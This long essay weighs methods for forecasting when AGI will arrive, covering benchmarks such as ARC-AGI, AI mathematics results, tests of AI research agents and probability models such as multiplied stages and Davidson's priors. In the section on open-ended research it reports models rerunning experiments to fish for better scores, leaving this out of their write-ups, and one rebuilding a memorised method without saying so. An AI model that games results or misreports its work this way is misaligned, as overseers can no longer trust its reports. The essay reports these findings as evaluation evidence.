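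| Forecasting sites and prediction markets | Good record on short, clear questions | They need a narrow definition of AGI, which probably makes their dates too early |
| Models based on computing power | Assumptions are explicit | Modest changes in assumptions can move the date by decades |
| Trend extrapolation | Uses measured data | Can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus |
| Companies' investment | Investors risk real money | The biggest investors also make the boldest forecasts |

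No AGI forecast has resolved yet, and nobody has systematically replicated the influential models, including Cotra's biological anchors. Benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and the people who build them are not always independent of the companies whose models they test. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

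Sarma and colleagues rate specific AGI dates as a signal with low robustness. They give their highest rating to trends in computing power, capital investment and the shift towards earlier forecasts across several methods. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, so a high rating doesn't mean a date is accurate.

The rating for the shift in forecasts looks too generous. Survey respondents, model builders and users of forecasting sites all saw ChatGPT, and many of them read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A long run of revisions in one direction also counts against the earlier forecasts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A forecaster who can tell that next year's news will bring her date forward should bring it forward now. Some of the news was a surprise,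 but forecasters who kept moving their dates forward for six years had probably been reacting too slowly.

RAND proposes forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that people find out whether they were right. There is a little evidence that this helps. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI researchers and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year the AI researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. It is unknown whether skill at forecasting two years ahead carries over to forecasting twenty years ahead.

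Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for both early and late AGI in the same way, and to decide in advance what signs would make them reconsider. One suggested sign is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. METR's estimate of the task length the best models can handle was nearly five hours when they wrote and about a working week by November 2026, so that sign may appear soon. But Sarma and colleagues warn against making such signs automatic triggers. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed.

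### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and question whether people should be asking when AGI will arrive. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. They offer the comparison as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

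In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan treats inventing a method, building products and spreading them through society as separate stages. He stresses that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. If the later stages are the slow ones, a setback in the laboratory should barely affect a forecast of economic change. Most companies haven't made full use of the models they can already buy, so they would still have plenty to do if no better model appeared for two years.

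This is still a long-range forecast, and it has no better record than the others. It relies on AI spreading much as electricity did, which is the kind of historical analogy that critics of AGI forecasts distrust. It also depends on when, if ever, "strong AGI" arrives. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.

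The label "normal technology" may also cover more than it seems to. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that a system able to do this would be AGI or close to it. If that is right, the dispute is partly about what to call the same future.

### Deciding without a trusted date

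Critics of long-range forecasts have a weaker case when they also dismiss forecasts of the inputs. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, and anyone who extended that trend would have forecast it well. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions and concluded that models generally do better than expert judgment.

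But a good forecast of computing power can serve as a forecast of AGI only if more computing power is enough to produce AGI. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress from steady work and money. Grind is fairly predictable. Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a famous open problem of that kind, but Patel noted that by November 2026 AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. An insight that can't be dated may come early or late, so an open problem is a reason to widen a forecast in both directions.

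People who refuse to forecast AGI still have to plan around some assumption about when it will arrive. A government that plans pensions and schools for 2045 as if work will be much the same as today is in effect betting against AGI by then, without stating the odds.

Some decisions need only a very rough forecast. Suppose that preparing for AGI by 2040 costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI does arrive by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above 2%, so people who put it at 20% and at 60% should both prepare. A setback that lowered someone's estimate from 60% to 20% would not change that decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for investments like this, such as government staff who can test AI systems. They also caution that such reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined damage is large enough, while the harms of bad regulation,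 such as research that never happens, are easy to overlook.

Other decisions do depend on the date. A government has to choose between strict safety rules that take effect next year, which make sense if AGI is close, and waiting to see how jobs change, which makes sense if AGI is decades away. It can't choose well without some view of which timeline is more likely.

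## Whether narrow systems can become general

Anyone who extends a curve of test scores towards AGI assumes that the tests measure something general. Suppose a forecaster follows twenty tests and one stops improving. If a single underlying ability drives all twenty scores, the other nineteen show that it is still growing, and the stall is probably a quirk of one test. If each score reflects a separate ability, progress on the other nineteen can't make up for the stall. All twenty scores could even keep rising while an untested ability stalls, and then the trend wouldn't measure general ability.

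### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of this mistake in the 1960s. When their programs proved simple theorems or played checkers, they described each success as a first step towards human intelligence. Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's summary that researchers believed they were "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so they counted any improvement as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared them to someone who thinks that a monkey climbing a tree has made progress towards landing on the moon.

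A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon. A chart of its height would show steady progress until it reached the top of the tree, with no earlier sign that climbing has a limit.

Dreyfus expected a limit because he thought that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A good driver sees what matters in a situation by relying on a background of experience, bodily habits and culture that nobody can fully write down. The AI programs of the time consisted of written rules and symbols, so he thought they could never acquire that background.

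Hubert Dreyfus was right that Herbert Simon's ten-year predictions would fail, but he underestimated how far programs could get without human know-how. In 1966 he said that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess, and then he lost to one, MIT's Mac Hack. His argument that know-how can't be reduced to rules also fits current systems less well, because neural networks learn from examples, somewhat as people acquire know-how, instead of following rules that someone wrote.

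Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that it is a fallacy to think narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that give the right answer for the wrong reason. An image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. Testing it on photographs from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the cows in them are also on grass. Mitchell points out that models had beaten people on tests with names like the Stanford Question Answering Dataset without being better than people at answering questions in general.

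Part of Mitchell's argument is out of date. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general AI were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. The first two led to nothing general, but OpenAI soon developed GPT-3 into ChatGPT. GPT-3 was therefore a real first step, though nobody could have identified it as the one in 2021 by how impressive its performance was. This supports Mitchell's warning about forecasts more than her claim that there is no continuum between narrow and general intelligence.

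### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec noticed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Perception and movement have been evolving in animals for about a billion years, while abstract reasoning is recent and, in his words, "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People find perception easy because most of it happens unconsciously.

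How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Mitchell cites Andrew Ng, a deep learning researcher who suggested in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. But much of what people do in a second, such as judging whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, depends on the abilities that Moravec thought hardest to copy. When researchers at Google DeepMind called Go one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine.

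Ege Erdil used Moravec's paradox to support his twenty-year forecast for the automation of remote work. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as looking things up and writing a report. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on work that evolution had prepared people for. If he is right, a forecaster who looked only at AI's speed at arithmetic or translation would expect it to master other tasks too soon.

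Moravec's paradox is less reliable than it used to be. Mitchell's list of things that are easy for people and hard for machines included carrying on a conversation, which chatbots can now do. But it also included walking down a crowded pavement, and robots are still clumsy.

### Skill and the ability to learn skills

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a way to measure what these critics thought was missing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and argued that only the second is intelligence. Much simplified, his measure is

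intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Two programs that play chess equally well would get the same rating, even if one needed 40 million practice games and the other 4,000. On Chollet's measure, the second is far more intelligent, provided its designers didn't build in more knowledge of chess. It is also more likely to pick up an unfamiliar game. Developers can produce skill at a task with enough data or hand-coded knowledge, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of ability on unfamiliar ones.

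The famous game-playing programs were narrow systems. Deep Blue could only play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers and several grandmasters had tuned for the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, starting from random weights and playing tens of millions of games, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

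Each AlphaZero network could play only one game, but reinforcement learning, the method used to train them, later helped teach language models to reason. A forecaster who ignored AlphaZero because its networks were narrow would have missed the importance of that method.

### The argument from general prediction

Language models may be different because their first training task covers almost everything that people write down. To predict the next move in the record of a chess game, it helps to understand chess. To predict the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story, it helps to have followed the clues. A model's pretraining loss is an average over all of these:

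loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

Each L is the loss on one kind of text, such as chess records or detective stories, and each w is that kind's share of the total. The model can lower its total loss by getting better at any kind of text. A rule that covers many cases often uses fewer parameters than memorising each case separately, which leaves more parameters for other text.

The formula also shows why some abilities arrive late. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model picks at random from a hundred possible answers. Its loss on those tokens is ln 100, or about 4.6. Learning to add would reduce that to zero but lower the overall loss by only 0.00046. Training therefore favours common patterns first, and a model can gain a new ability with very little change in its overall loss.

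Dreyfus would have objected that a lot of know-how never gets into text. People rarely write down how they keep their balance, and scientists seldom publish their failed ideas. Another danger is that a model learns shortcuts, since it can often guess the murderer in a detective story from the genre's conventions instead of the clues.

Even so, the results look very different from those of chess and Go programs. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old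 ciphers* (October 2026) that an engineer used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours.

One model can still be a collection of narrow skills, each learned from its own training data. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models heavily on mathematics and code, so success in those areas doesn't prove generality. The ciphers are better evidence, because an unsolved cipher has no published answer to memorise, and companies probably put little effort into training models to read Napoleonic letters.

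### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed his own tests to measure learning rather than stored skill. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids that change according to a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these puzzles and games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

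| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | – | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), and the March figure from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Mowshowitz quotes the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

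One would expect scores like these if models had become much better at learning. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It worked out each game's rules, wrote them down in a compact form and planned with them. But ARC Prize counted only the actions taken inside the game. Chollet's measure also divides by earlier experience, and Astra had trained on far more text than any person could read.

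The two setups score differently because they handle memory differently. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI found that these two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the standard setup. A forecaster who had taken the low scores as proof of a missing ability would have been wrong, at least about that game, because much of the problem was how the test handled memory.

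Developers may also have trained for the test. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes how researchers start working directly on a new test once it is within reach of current techniques. The final puzzles are not public, but their format is, so anyone can practise on similar ones.

Narrow programs can do well on these tests too. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents a puzzle solver with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch only on ARC puzzles. After an hour and a half of training, it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither program can write a sentence, but both scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than o3, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. So a rise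 from 3% to 13% would not have been evidence of general ability.

Specialised engineering can greatly raise a modest model's score. In the 2026 competition, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year before (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open-weight language model. Separate agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent revised their answers. On ARC-AGI-3 a similar system scored 75.56%. Frieder didn't train it on the test games, so it had to learn each one, using a method designed by a person, in which it tested guesses and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules.

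Marcus, who has criticised claims about AI progress for years, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he felt vindicated because it built explicit symbolic models of the games, as he had long said AI would need to. He didn't accept the result as proof of AGI, and expected the model to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work.

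A test on a different game gives the optimists some independent support. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports on an Epoch AI test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially with practice. The test measures learning directly, on a game that few developers are likely to have trained for, but ten rounds of a board game are very different from six months in a job.

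### Mathematics in 2026

AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network that stays connected when any single link is cut, one can choose a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution was a faster kind of algorithm for linear programming, the standard method for dividing up limited resources. The other disproved a conjecture about how many steps it takes to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another. The Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict, was also proved with AI that month.

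These results show that language models can do more than repeat what people already know. They cover several distant branches of mathematics, and at least the first came from a model that people also use for ordinary office work.

These mathematical results are weaker evidence of generality than they look. In 2021, Mitchell had already listed complex mathematical problems among the tasks that are relatively easy for machines, and Moravec's paradox suggests that machines would prove great theorems before they could tidy a kitchen. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well. A proof is either right or wrong, a computer can often check it, and a model can discard a thousand failed attempts with little consequence. The model behind the cycle double cover proof did badly at two-dimensional puzzle games, which puzzled even OpenAI.

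In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they regard solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. If they are right, AI has become very good at the part of mathematics that is easiest to score.

### Tests of open-ended research

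AI research is the most important test of general ability for forecasts, because models that could do all of it might develop whatever other abilities AI still lacks. Two studies in 2026 tested whether models could do AI research, and the models did badly in both.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an Epoch AI test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper describing it, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable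 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

The newer GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the human paper in training. It got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without disclosing this, and still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but stopped after several experiments failed. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying one out.

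The comparison is harsh because Epoch AI picked a method that had already succeeded, and nobody knows how many human teams with the same budget would have found anything as good. A fairer test would also give the task to people.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to doing that. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and asked the original researchers to review what the agents wrote. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. They did all the engineering without help. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

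Most of the failures came from poor judgment. The agents proposed much the same ideas as the human researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers found later and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of trying a different approach.

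Kirgis and colleagues mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, and repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, with very similar results. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, since agents that could produce an acceptable paper 30% of the time would still fail both attempts 49% of the time. But the low scores and the unspent money suggest that the agents failed more because of poor judgment than bad luck.

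Models have improved since then. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

### From checkable to uncheckable work

Training a model to reason through problems with checkable answers could also help it with other work. A model that learns to break a problem into parts, detect contradictions and go back to an earlier step can use the same methods on a legal argument or a business plan.

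There is also good reason to think the model will lack the important habit of judging its own work, because a computer does the checking for it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could run experiments competently, but they couldn't tell a publishable result from a poor one or recognise when to start again.

The evidence is thin and mixed. OpenAI's o3 owed much of its advantage over GPT-4o to reasoning training, but it scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have checkable answers. So in 2025 the benefits didn't reliably extend even to unfamiliar checkable problems. But models also improved at designing new evaluations, which is work that computers can't score. METR's ratings of that work rose from clearly inadequate to borderline within a year. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has found that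 its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, and people disagree about what the difference means.

METR's result doesn't show that reasoning training caused the improvement, because developers improved pretraining in the same year. They can also train a model on work with no checkable answer, such as essays or research plans, by having another model grade it. But if the grades are inaccurate, the model will learn to produce work that scores well even when it is bad.

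A constant lag of a year or two in judgment would hardly affect a forecast of AGI in the 2040s, but a growing lag could make the forecast far too early. The same is true of the gap between METR's benchmark and real work.

### The result that would settle it

To test the effect of reasoning training directly, developers could make two copies of a pretrained model and train just one to reason, using only mathematics and code. Experts would then grade both copies on work that no computer can check, such as research proposals or plans for treating a patient, without knowing which copy produced which. A large advantage for the trained copy would show that the skill carries over to such work.

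To find out whether skill learned on checkable problems carries over far enough for AGI, researchers would need a much larger version of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who already plan to test newer models on more papers. If the study used thirty unpublished papers from several fields, an agent with a true success rate of 30% would have only about a 1 in 44,000 chance of failing on all of them. Reviewers should see human and AI papers mixed together, without names. If a model that had practised only on checkable problems wrote acceptable papers about as often as the human researchers, narrow success would have become general, and a stall on a single benchmark should barely change anyone's forecast. If its papers kept failing while its scores in mathematics and code continued to rise, forecasters should stop using those scores to predict when AGI will arrive.

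## How to weigh obstacles that are still open

Until someone runs a test like that, forecasters have to guess how much each unsolved problem matters. Poor judgment, forgetting and clumsy robots might each delay AGI by two years, by thirty or not at all. A forecaster can estimate a probability from these obstacles by multiplying the chances of overcoming each one, by working out a yearly chance from past failures, by counting how long earlier obstacles lasted, or by asking a panel. These methods give very different answers, and one more bad year should change the forecast by a different amount under each.

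### Multiplying the chances

If AGI needs several things to go right, the chance of AGI is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked in AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI, and both thought transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100. But the contest defined it strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work, at under $25 an hour and on a large scale, and listed ten things that had to happen by 2043.

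| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| It costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
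| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| An economic depression doesn't | 95% | 0.40% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" put the chance of inventing the necessary algorithms at 60%, partly because AI had not mastered four easier tasks after decades of work: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with only 302 neurons. Driving has since improved, as Waymo's taxis show, and AI has advanced much further in mathematics, so a figure well above 60% is now easy to defend. A figure close to 100% is not, because in 2026 models still wrote poor research papers and lost what they had learned when a session ended.

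They put the chance of fast learning at 40% because people learn most skills by practising, with each attempt building on the last. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef can. If AGI arrived in 2038 and then needed twenty years to learn a profession, it would miss the deadline. This obstacle has largely gone in mathematics and code, because a model can make thousands of attempts at once and a computer can check them. It remains for work where real-world feedback is slow.

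The cost step lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that matching this on 2023 hardware would cost about $1 million an hour. They expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective, so AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed at most about a thousandth of the brain's computation.

For cognitive work, 16% now looks much too low. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could spend about $21 an hour on model use, and they did all the engineering for less than half of that. But the papers the agents wrote were bad, and nobody knows what good judgment will cost.

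The robot requirement was about 40 million a year, each lasting 20,000 hours and costing at most about $200,000. Robots in 2026 are still clumsy and manufacturers are far from that scale, so the 60% estimate may still be fair. Anyone who thinks AGI doesn't need a body can set the probability of this step to 100%, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest.

Chip production has grown much faster than they expected. They put Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about $16 billion a year in early 2023 and described its growth of 50% a year as "blistering". At that rate, revenue would have grown less than fivefold by late 2026, but it grew about 27-fold, to roughly $430 billion a year. Part of the increase came from higher prices, and power plants still take years to build, but the 46% estimate also looks low now.

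The other five steps have hardly been tested. By late 2026 no government had halted AI development, and no AI had persuaded people to stop. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied a 40% chance of a severe war by a 75% chance that it would delay AGI past the deadline. Their main concern was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips were made. Superforecasters' estimates implied a 36% chance of a conflict there within 15 years. At that rate, there was about a 90% chance of three and a half years without one, so the peace so far is weak evidence. The absence of a severe pandemic or a depression is also weak evidence, and the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 shows that investment could still fall sharply.

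Suppose a forecaster raises the probability of the algorithms step to 80%, fast learning to 70%, cost to 60% and chips to 70%, and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The total rises from 0.4% to 5.3%, or to 8.9% without the robot step. Both totals are still low, though they are at least thirteen times the original figure.

This method makes a forecast very sensitive to setbacks. Halving the chance of any one step halves the overall probability, even if the other nine steps look very likely. Delays also matter more when a forecast has a deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would probably arrive in the last five years of that period, so a delay of even a few years could push it past the deadline.

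### The multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% for all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have given him a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, and he went on to win the nomination.

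Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes. They don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough after assuming the earlier ones succeed. They overlook other routes, so they treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. And they avoid extreme figures like 98%, so every stage they add lowers the overall probability, even one that is almost certain.

The first mistake can be enormous. If ten steps each have a 60% chance and are independent, the chance of passing them all is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Now suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, AGI is easier to build than it looks and every step has a 90% chance. In the other it is harder and every step has a 30% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance on average, but the chance of passing all ten is

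(0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) / 2 ≈ 17%

The multiplication rule is still correct here, but a forecaster who uses 60% for all ten steps fails to account for earlier successes. Once the first step succeeds, the easy world becomes more likely, so the second step has a 75% chance. If each step succeeds, the chance rises to 84% for the third, 88% for the fourth, and close to 90% for later ones.

Correlation between steps also makes a forecast less robust. Suppose one of the ten steps fails but turns out to be unnecessary. If the steps are independent, the chance of passing the other nine stays at 1%. In the two-world example, that chance falls from 19% to 5%, because the failure is evidence that AGI is hard.

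*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* offers a way to check whether steps are independent. If two dozen independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 29%. For that chance to reach 90%, each step would need a 99.6% chance. If a sensible overall estimate requires such extreme figures, the steps probably aren't independent.

In a forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a critic argued that strength in one area can also make up for weakness in another. If five random quantities each have an even chance of being above average, the chance that their sum is above average is one half, not 1/32, because they don't all have to be high. In the same way, very efficient algorithms could make up for disappointing chips. The critic added that existing models already matched people on many visual tasks, using millions of times less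 computation than the essay's estimate for the brain would imply.

Sanders replied that the essay's figures were already conditional, because he and Allyn-Feuer had assumed faster chip production, more war and more regulation in a world on its way to AGI. The critic conceded that the cost step allowed for software far more efficient than the brain. On learning, Sanders agreed that running many copies in parallel would help, but he couldn't see how an AI would become the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once.

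Sanders's reply answers the charge that the paper's estimates weren't conditional, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were raised enough. If algorithms could do every human job, learning would probably have turned out to be easier than it looked in 2023, so 40% for fast learning seems low.

Multiplying can still be useful. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends his own such calculation about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. He had wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive to add stages. Listing the stages makes a forecaster think through what has to happen and guards against the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take.

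*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out the opposite mistake, in which a forecaster inflates a probability by listing many alternative routes. Five independent routes to AGI, each with a 20% chance of working, give a 67% chance that at least one works. If all five instead depend on the same missing idea, that chance may be barely more than 20%.

### A yearly chance learned from failure

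The next method doesn't need a list of obstacles. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks how likely that person should think AGI is in the coming years. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the model treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed.

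Let f be the chance of success in the first year. After n failed years, the chance in the next year is

1 / (n + 1/f)

and the chance of success within the next k years is

k / (n + 1/f + k − 1)

A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace sets f at one half. That gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, but it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. To find a more realistic f, Davidson listed eleven ambitious research efforts in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and considered how often new technologies transform work and society. He settled on 1/300 but considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable.

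With f = 1/300, the yearly chance of AGI after 64 years without it is 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Ten more failed years would lower the yearly chance only to 1/374. The forecast is robust because of the choice of f, since starting with 1/300 is like having already seen about 300 years of failure.

The median date is less stable. If the annual chance of AGI is 1/364 and falling, AGI has even odds of arriving within 363 years. After ten more years without AGI, the median wait would be 373 years. The median date would then be twenty years later than before, ten because of the time that passed and ten because the annual chance fell.

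The model doesn't include any information about how AI is progressing. In 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the model counts that year as one more failure, the same as 1974, when British funding had collapsed. A breakthrough therefore changes its forecast no more than a setback does. Davidson says he left out evidence about how close AGI is, and he offered the result as a starting point.

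When he counted researchers' working years instead of calendar years, his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted growth in computing power, it rose to 15%. Both estimates were higher because the inputs were growing quickly, so they would fall if that growth slowed. They also need updating. His central case had spending on computing for the largest AI system reaching $1 billion by 2036, but by 2025 Todd thought the biggest technology companies could afford $10 billion.

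Davidson combined the versions into a central estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% should fall to 4.6%. It hasn't arrived, so 4.6% is now the model's forecast. The estimate fell mostly because five of the sixteen years have passed.

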